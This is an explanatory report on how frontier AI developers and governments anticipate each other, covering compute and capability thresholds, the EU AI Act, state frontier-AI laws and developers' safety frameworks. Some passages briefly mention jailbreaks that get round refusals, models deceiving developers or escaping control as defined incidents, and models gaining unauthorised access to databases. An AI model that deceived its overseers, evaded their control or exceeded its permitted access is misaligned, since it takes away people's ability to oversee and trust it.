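# How AI developers and governments anticipate each other's responses to advanced capabilities

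## Who is trying to predict whom, and why does it matter?

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence models, and governments have begun asking them to submit reports, give early access and occasionally withdraw a model. Each side has to commit before it knows what the other will do. Companies set release dates and sign up customers before they know whether officials will object, while officials draft rules without knowing what next year's models can do or how much the companies will tell them. Guessing wrong can be expensive, as Anthropic, one of these companies, found in June 2026 when a US government order took two of its models offline.

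The models in question are frontier models, meaning those among the most capable when they are released. Developers are the companies that train them, and the best known are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They face several governments at once. A developer in California answers to the state and federal governments, and also to the European Union if it sells there.

### What each side wants to know

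A developer with a nearly finished model wants to know whether a government will act on it, when, how severely and with which legal instrument. The instrument deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it determines what officials can demand and how long the demand is likely to last. A request for test results takes up some staff time, while an order to suspend a released model removes something customers have already built on. A statute stays in force until a legislature repeals it, whereas a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature.

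A developer can look up some of what it needs to predict a government's response. Where a law contains a trigger, a defined event or measurement that obliges or permits a government to act, the company can work out in advance whether its model will meet it. Discretionary intervention, which is action under a broad existing power without any published trigger, is much harder to predict. The company has to reason from what officials did last time and what they seem worried about now, and it may not know which officials to watch. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay written after the June 2026 episode, argues that nobody has settled who in the United States has the authority to decide whether a frontier model is released, delayed, restricted or modified.

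Governments want to know what capabilities are coming and when, and whether companies will disclose what they find, hold back a dangerous model voluntarily, comply with new rules, or move their business elsewhere. Companies hold most of the evidence about coming capabilities. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the resulting problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench a rule that does not work, and one that waits may leave the public exposed to a serious risk. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, tries to address this dilemma. It relies on developers to design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it, and gives public bodies the power to check. This is a sensible approach when governments know so little, but it depends on a prediction about how candid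 companies will be when it is inconvenient for them.

A voluntary scheme depends even more on predicting what developers will do. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that invites developers to let the government examine certain models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if agencies define the covered models narrowly, or if the review period is too short to find the risks. The first depends entirely on what companies choose to do, and the scheme itself gives agencies no way to compel them.

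Government intervention can drive away customers as well as companies. The Cairo Review essay argues that each expansion of Washington's leverage over releases makes openly downloadable models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive, because buyers think they are less exposed to a sudden American decision. This is an argument about incentives, and the essay offers no figures for it, but an official would want to estimate this loss of customers before intervening.

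### Thresholds, safety frameworks and jailbreaks

Rule-makers have two main ways to set the point at which a rule applies to a frontier model. One is a compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. These are usually counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Compute thresholds appeal to both developers and governments because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, from the number of chips and the length of the run, so nobody has to argue about what the model can do.

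Compute is only a proxy for capability, and a fixed compute threshold soon becomes outdated. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold equal to the world's largest training run would be a fifth of the largest run a year later and a twenty-fifth after two years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 scenarios range widely, from 61 to 528 models, but even in the lowest, a rule meant for a few companies' largest projects would cover dozens of models.

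A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as find and exploit software flaws unaided. This is closer to what governments worry about, but it is harder to plan around, because a developer may not know whether a model meets the threshold until it has built the model and testers have spent time with it. Two competent teams can also disagree about the result.

Capability thresholds also appear in developers' own safety frameworks, which are published documents setting out which capabilities call for which safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, high capability in cyber operations, in biology and chemistry, or in AI self-improvement brings stronger controls. Officials can use such a framework to see in advance what the company itself regards as dangerous. It can also work against the company. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too risky for general release and gave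 it only to selected organisations. The Cairo Review read this decision as conceding the premise behind state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. Officials could as easily read it as proof that companies can restrain themselves without being told to, so a developer in that position has to guess, among other things, which reading they will adopt.

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to refuse. It might be a cleverly worded request or a long series of innocent-looking ones. Jailbreaks matter for prediction because a model can pass every test before release and still become a government's concern a week later, when somebody finds a way round the refusals. A developer can estimate how often this happens in general but can hardly predict when it will happen.

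Governments have set up their own testers so that they depend less on what companies tell them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards and report their findings to their governments, but neither issues licences. Much of the institutes' value comes from testing models before release, which has depended largely on developers' consent. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI promised it access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier company or require anyone to publish the test results.

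### Forecasts, plans and signals

AI developers and governments constantly talk about the future, and what they say can be a forecast, a plan or a signal. A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen. A plan is what somebody will do if it happens. A signal is something said to change what the other side does.

A developer's head of policy might tell a newspaper that a proposed licensing law would drive research abroad. The remark could be a forecast, a plan or a signal. If it is a forecast, anyone can check it once the law has passed. If it is a plan, the company has presumably looked at sites and estimated the cost of moving. If it is a signal, it is meant for legislators and succeeds best when they drop the bill, but then nobody finds out whether the research would have left. This problem recurs throughout the subject, because effective warnings tend to prevent the events that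 would show whether they were accurate.

Forecasts, plans and signals therefore need different tests. If a forecaster gives each of many events a 70 per cent chance, about seven in ten should happen. A plan for an unlikely event can be good even if the event never happens. The test of a signal is whether the other side changed course, so a bluff can do as well as a sincere signal.

Officials mix the three as freely as companies do. In January 2024 the Biden administration was putting into effect a new duty on developers to report their safety tests. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told an interviewer that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before release and that companies "need to meet that bar", as Carrier Management (2024) reported. But the duty only obliged companies to hand over information and set no level of safety that a model had to reach. Buchanan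 may have been describing what the president hoped for, but a company lawyer would have had good reason to hear a signal about what might follow if the reports looked bad.

That same month, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said companies would have to tell the government every time they trained a new large language model, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. Her description was broader than the legal text. She did not say when the requirement would start or what the government might do with the information. A developer could therefore look up what would trigger a report but not how the government would respond to it.

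A draft bill circulated by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review essay interprets the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning, not as an immediate policy. That seems the most natural reading, but whatever the senator intended, a developer who sees the phrase and wants to avoid nationalisation might well behave differently.

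### The reporting rule that disappeared

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, shows all of this on a small scale. According to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023), the order codified voluntary commitments that leading companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had made to the White House that July. Officials therefore had some reason to expect compliance.

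The order (Federal Register, 2023) combines both kinds of threshold. It concerns "dual-use foundation models", which it defines mainly by capability, as large, general models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against those uses, which makes sense if one doubts that the safeguards will hold.

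Capability was too vague to administer straight away, so the order used compute instead. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require reports from companies developing such models or showing an intent to develop them. Until the secretary set better technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report their current and planned training, the security of their model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. Running at full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or between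 eleven and twelve days.

Commerce met the deadline. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) listed the reporting duty among the administration's completed actions.

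BIS then proposed a rule to make the arrangement permanent, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of any training run above the threshold that they planned for the next six months, and answered its questions within 30 days. A company would have kept filing for seven quarters after its last reportable activity to confirm that it had nothing to add. The bureau put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, which is not much for companies of this size. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and said the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced.

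That last forecast was reasonable about the technology but did not account for politics. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a public tracker of AI rules, was based on a mid-November copy and still listed the rule as a proposal. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The order is item (ggg) in a list of 78 orders and memoranda in the Trump administration's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It had lasted less than fifteen months, a shorter time than the seven quarters over which BIS had proposed to collect follow-up filings from a company with nothing to report.

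xAI's Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 operations, came out the following month. Epoch AI counts only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate, and the order also covered planned training, so the rule may still have applied to some companies. The survey did collect information, but the companies had prepared for a continuing duty at a threshold that no released model is publicly known to have crossed while the order was in force.

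It is hard to say how much they lost by it. Red-team results and security plans are useful whether or not the government asks for them, and the bureau itself estimated that the paperwork would be modest. Trump's order left the Defense Production Act in place and told officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate", so developers were unsure for a while what remained. It would have been a larger error to conclude from the revocation in January 2025 that Washington had lost interest in examining frontier models. Within seventeen months, in June 2026, Trump issued an order that gave agencies some tasks that, according to the Congressional Research Service, resemble those in the order he had rescinded. The new order covered models based on their cyber capability instead of their compute, and participation was voluntary.

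## What can set off government oversight of an advanced AI model?

Since President Trump revoked the Biden reporting rule, the binding rules for frontier models have come from the European Union, California, New York and Illinois. A developer planning a large training run in late 2026 has to check it against the laws of all four. Australia has a proposed law, and several bills in Congress would require audits, evaluations before release or ways to shut down a dangerous system. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, noted in November 2026 that Congress had not yet passed any of them.

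These laws have five kinds of triggers: training compute, measured capability, company size, an incident and a calendar date. Many duties depend on several of these at once. Illinois, for instance, will start requiring audits in 2028, and only from companies that have trained a model above a certain size and earned more than a certain amount.

### What each kind of trigger catches and misses

A compute threshold covers models trained with a large amount of computation, including some that turn out to be harmless, but it misses smaller models with dangerous specialised abilities. In the findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose a serious risk in future and may need another law.

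A capability threshold triggers oversight based on what a model can do, however little it cost to train. It misses capabilities that testers did not look for or failed to elicit. The US order of June 2026 uses this kind of threshold, with a classified cyber benchmark. The three state laws require the largest developers to define, publish and follow their own capability thresholds, rather than setting one for them.

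A company's size, which the states measure by revenue, is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. The states use a size threshold to spare companies that would struggle to pay for compliance. The threshold of $500 million a year includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory inside a large technology group is not spared. But a start-up could raise billions and train one of the largest models in the world before it had much revenue. New York originally defined large developers by compute and then switched to revenue, which narrowed the group, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

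Incident triggers catch dangers that nobody thought to test for, but only after something has gone wrong, and the three states set high thresholds. They define a "critical safety incident" almost identically. The definition covers theft of model weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, if this kills or injures someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. "Catastrophic" means that a model contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,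 or escaped its developer's or user's control.

Many alarming events would not meet this definition. Singer and colleagues write in the Carnegie report that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. If a break-in like that injured nobody and cost the victim $50 million, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the definition describes. The theft of a model's weights would not by itself have to be reported either. Officials who hope to learn from near misses will therefore depend on what companies choose to tell them.

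Some oversight begins on a date set in law, but legislators keep moving these dates, which makes them harder to predict. The EU had set 2 August 2026 as the date for its rules on stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, postponed the rules to 2 December 2027. New York's RAISE Act was originally due to start 90 days after becoming law, in March 2026, but an amendment delayed it until January 2027. Both delays benefited companies that had put off preparing, though companies could not safely have counted on either. The EU amendment did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, which matters most to frontier developers.

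Discretionary intervention needs none of these triggers, only a broad enough power, such as the US power to control exports.

### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* puts a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with appropriate tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, but a developer may dispute that presumption.

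The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or learning that the model will meet it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points to a passage in the act's recitals on how much planning such training takes, which implies that companies should know in advance that they will pass the threshold. The notice is therefore due soon after a company commits to a planned training run, perhaps months before release. This gives the Commission something like the early view of companies' plans that the Biden reporting rule was supposed to give the US government.

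When a developer sends the notice, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects that argument to rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). But a company that notifies before training has no model to test, so it can offer little beyond a forecast and results from earlier models. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

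The European Commission may also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. According to the Commission's published questions and answers, the criteria include capability evaluations, number of users, scalability and access to tools. The number of users measures a model's reach, which does not fit well into any of the five kinds of trigger, and a developer cannot know it before launch. Six months after designation, a company can ask for a reassessment if it gives new and detailed reasons. If that fails, the company must wait another six months to ask again.

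The developer of a model with systemic-risk status must evaluate it, test it adversarially, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents to the Commission, and protect it against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transitional period for models already on the market by then. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

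Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request information, request access to a model for its own evaluations, and require measures to reduce risk. It can also fine a developer, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for developers with a turnover above €500 million.

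The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. A developer can reasonably expect questions before a fine. But this is only how officials intend to act, and they could turn to those powers sooner if a model alarmed them.

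### California, New York and Illinois

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but some of the Illinois law's duties start a year later.

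Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in these states anyway. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. Moving the head office would therefore not help a developer much in avoiding them. Connecticut has also passed a law, but Tam describes it as narrower, focused on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risk.

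All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which the model practises tasks and receives a score). Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

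In California, every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each release, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Internal use merits this reporting because a company may use its best model for its own research long before anyone outside has seen it.

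The deadlines for reporting incidents differ more than the definitions do. California allows 15 days from discovery. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. From January 2027, a company covered by all three laws will presumably report incidents within 72 hours in all three states.

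New York adds something close to a registration requirement. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the developer's main owners and contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years. An office within the Department of Financial Services receives the statements and can adopt further reporting requirements itself, so companies trying to predict their duties in New York have reason to watch that office as well as the legislature.

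Illinois goes furthest by requiring annual independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* highlights this requirement, which California and New York lack. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. Under this text, the auditor sees unredacted documents, reports any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

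| Law | Trigger | Duty | Deadline | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or other evidence of high-impact capabilities | Notify the Commission | Two weeks after meeting the condition or knowing that the model will meet it | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk status, including by designation | Evaluate, reduce risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Applicable since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | The same fine; also restriction, withdrawal or recall |
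| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Release report; incident reports | At or before release; 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Attorney General | None in the penalty clause |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Also safety framework, risk summaries, internal-use reports | Since 1 January 2026; internal-use reports normally every three months | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
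| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Release report; incident reports | From 1 January 2027; 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger to life | Attorney General | None in the main penalty clause |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Also safety framework, risk summaries, disclosure statement | From 1 January 2027; statement every two years | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |
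| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Release report; incident reports | From 1 January 2027; 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger to life | Attorney General | None in the main penalty clause |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Also disclosure statement, safety framework, annual audit | Statement from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General; state emergency management agency | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |

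The main penalty clauses in all three state laws apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that conceals an incident breaks the law, but those clauses don't fine it. The fines are not much of a deterrent for large developers either. A million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that could incur it, compared with 3 per cent or more in the EU.

None of the three laws lets officials block a release because they think the model is dangerous. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is persuasive as long as someone in government reads the documents and can act on them.

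### A worked example

Developers can estimate training compute with a simple approximation:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in its training data. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

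Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, so that N = 2×10^11 and D = 2×10^13. Then

C = 6 × (2×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 2.4×10^25.

This is 2.4 times the EU threshold of 10^25 operations and a little under a quarter of California's. If the run takes 60 days at a steady pace, it passes the EU threshold on day 25. The company's two weeks to notify the Commission start earlier, when it settles on the model's size and the amount of data, because it knows then that the run will pass the threshold. The model triggers no oversight in California, New York or Illinois.

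Suppose the company raises the number of tokens to 9×10^13 without changing the model's size. Compute rises to 1.08×10^26, which is above the states' threshold. The company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts the run, because the definition covers anyone who has begun training and intends to use that much compute. But the margin is only 8 per cent, and 6ND is too rough to settle such a close case. The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic, and it overstates the total for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, unless N counts only the parameters in use. A company this close to the threshold would need a proper count of its compute from its own records.

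The company could also cross the threshold later than it expects. If the main training run uses 8×10^13 tokens, it takes 9.6×10^25 operations, which is just below the threshold. If the company then uses another 5×10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.01×10^26 and the model is over the threshold.

Revenue matters only if the company's model is large enough. Suppose the company runs the larger version in 2027, having earned $400 million in 2026. In California it has to publish the short release report and report incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a framework. If its revenue reaches $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, because the laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year. It then needs a framework, quarterly summaries of internal risks and a disclosure statement in New York and Illinois, and it can be fined.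 It must also commission an audit in Illinois starting 90 days after it first qualifies, at the end of March 2028. A company with $5 billion in revenue whose largest model took 2.4×10^25 operations would have none of these duties. The EU has no revenue test for systemic risk, although bigger companies face bigger fines.

### The argument over compute thresholds

Critics of compute thresholds object that compute is only a proxy for capability, and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers halve that amount every year. A model as capable and as dangerous as the one that took 1.08×10^26 operations would take 2.7×10^25 two years later, so a company could train it without becoming a frontier developer in any of the three states. After four years it would take about 6.8×10^24, which is below the EU's threshold as well.

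The EU's legislators anticipated this. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, but it does not specify whether to raise or lower them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the thresholds, so that they keep catching the same capabilities. The rapid growth of frontier training runs is a reason to raise them if the aim is to catch only the frontier. Developers can therefore expect a change at some point, but they can't tell whether it will cover more models or fewer.

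California's process is slower. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The New York and Illinois legislatures act separately, so the three states could easily end up with different figures instead of the 10^26 they now share.

Distillation is a second way to stay under a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. The EU guidelines partly address this by counting a smaller variant of a general-purpose model as a general-purpose model too. But that status brings only the basic duties, and systemic risk has a separate test. The state laws count the compute a developer spends on modifying a "preceding foundation model". This clearly includes fine-tuning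 a large model, but on its face it does not include training a new small model on the large one's output. A company that makes both models is already a frontier developer because of the large one, but a rival that distilled the large model from outside might have no duties. Pinsent Masons suggests that the Chinese developer DeepSeek changes the relevance of the EU's FLOP count.

Computation at the time of use is even harder for these laws to handle, because thresholds based on training do not count it. Many models give better answers if they can work through a problem at length first. The 200-billion-parameter model in the example needs roughly 4×10^11 operations to produce one token, or about two per parameter. A thousand tokens of reasoning take 4×10^14 operations and a million take 4×10^17. A customer can therefore use a thousand times as much computation on a difficult problem, and perhaps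 solve it, while the training total stays at 2.4×10^25.

Defenders of compute thresholds mainly reply that a developer can still know its compute before training begins, so officials can hear about the model while there is time to ask questions. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider, in its yearly review, whether companies could tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. Compute does very well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because outsiders can usually only estimate a run's compute from the chips and time involved.

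Under these laws, a company whose model crosses the threshold mostly has to produce documents and submit them. Including a harmless model wastes some effort, and in the EU the developer can contest the result. Crowell & Moring counts only a handful of models above 10^26 today, so for now the states' threshold covers roughly the companies that legislators had in mind. Compute seems a good way to decide which companies have to answer questions first. But falling below the threshold is poor evidence that a model is safe, and an official who treated it as proof of safety would be ignoring the California legislature's own findings.

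### Why capability is harder to measure and predict

A capability threshold avoids most of these objections because it is tied more directly to the harm. A model that can break into a hospital's network unaided is dangerous however much its developer spent on training, and whether it learned the skill from raw text or from another model's answers. Such a threshold also does not need revising each time chips improve.

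A capability threshold based on what a model "can" do is incomplete unless it specifies how many attempts count. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack in 2 per cent of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will nearly always record a failure, while a tester who allows 50 independent attempts has a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64). An attacker who can easily keep trying is in the second tester's position.

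It is also much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one, because failures are weak evidence. If a model fails a task 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, because a model with that rate would produce 20 straight failures about one time in 20. More runs would narrow the range, but long and realistic tasks are expensive to repeat. Results also depend on the tools that testers supply, how skilfully they prompt the model, and whether they switch off its refusals first.

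Predicting a model's capabilities is harder still. A developer can work out C from two numbers in its own plan, but it has no comparable formula for predicting whether the finished model will be able to carry out a particular attack. The method of measurement may also change in the meantime, so a company planning a model for next year might face tests that do not exist yet. The European Commission has said that its AI Office intends to clarify how it will classify models with systemic risk, drawing on work by the Commission's research centre.

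The states avoid much of this by leaving each large developer to set its own capability thresholds and penalising it if it fails to follow its own framework. This makes the trigger about as predictable for the company as it could be, but it also gives the company a reason to write vague thresholds, because precise and demanding ones are easier to breach. The Illinois audits may not change that. Under the engrossed text, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, but does not have to judge whether the thresholds are sensible. A company could therefore pass with a threshold so high that no model it builds will ever meet it.

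## How do AI developers forecast what governments will do?

AI developers seldom publish a probability that a government will regulate them or block a model, though they are more willing to publish other estimates. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Outsiders have to infer developers' expectations of governments from what the companies assume in their safety frameworks, tell investors and ask of lawmakers. All of this evidence is biased, because companies write for readers whom they want to persuade or who might sue them.

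### What safety frameworks assume

Many safety frameworks grew out of if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky described in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A developer promises that if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, it will put certain protections in place and delay or stop work until they are ready. One of Karnofsky's examples is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was an early example. In it, the company pledged to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities.

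A developer loses little by keeping such a promise if rivals have made the same one or a government holds everybody to it, but it loses a great deal if a rival carries on. The frameworks of 2024 and 2025 have escape clauses for that case. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, but it then had to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in September 2025 that its precautions might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It also aimed to inform government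 authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

All three developers seem to have thought it quite possible that a rival would skip the precautions and that no government would stop that rival in time.

Anthropic went further with version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It drops the pledge to pause and relies on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. According to *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition makes most sense if the company expected no government to impose a pause on the whole industry, because a lead would hardly matter if every developer had to stop.

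Anthropic may have had other reasons to drop the pledge. It was growing fast and preparing to sell shares, which gave it commercial reasons whatever it expected from Washington. SB 53 had also taken effect less than two months earlier and, as Anthropic noted in a post on its compliance, required it to publish a framework. Because it could now be fined for breaking that framework, it had a reason to remove any promise it was not sure it could keep. The rewrite is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic did not count on government help, but weak evidence of how unlikely it thought that help was.

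If Anthropic did expect Congress to stay out of AI safety, it was right for at least the next eight months. But the government acted against the company on other grounds. That same February, as Nolan recounts, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let officials use its models for every lawful purpose, and objected in particular to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated the company a "supply-chain risk". An if-then framework is little use for predicting such actions, because it covers what the company will do at a given level of danger, and this dispute was about which customers could use the models and for what purposes.

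Developers' frameworks have been a better guide to state legislation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state bills, the EU AI Act and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026, found that the most pro-regulatory state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A developer in 2024 could have forecast the first state laws fairly well by reading its own framework and those of its competitors. This is partly because developers helped choose among the bills. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before the governor signed it, saying that it preferred federal rules but that "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington".

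### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic published its Form S-1, the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. The risk factors take up nearly a third of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Investors can sue over a material risk that a company left out but rarely over one that never materialised, so a risk's presence in the filing is poor evidence that the company thinks it likely.

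The tense of Anthropic's verbs is more informative, because a statement that something "has" happened reports experience, while a warning that something "could" happen may only show that the company's lawyers are thorough. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, quotes the company as saying that its public positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract" criticism from influential politicians. The company then lists possible consequences: investigations, selective application of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff.

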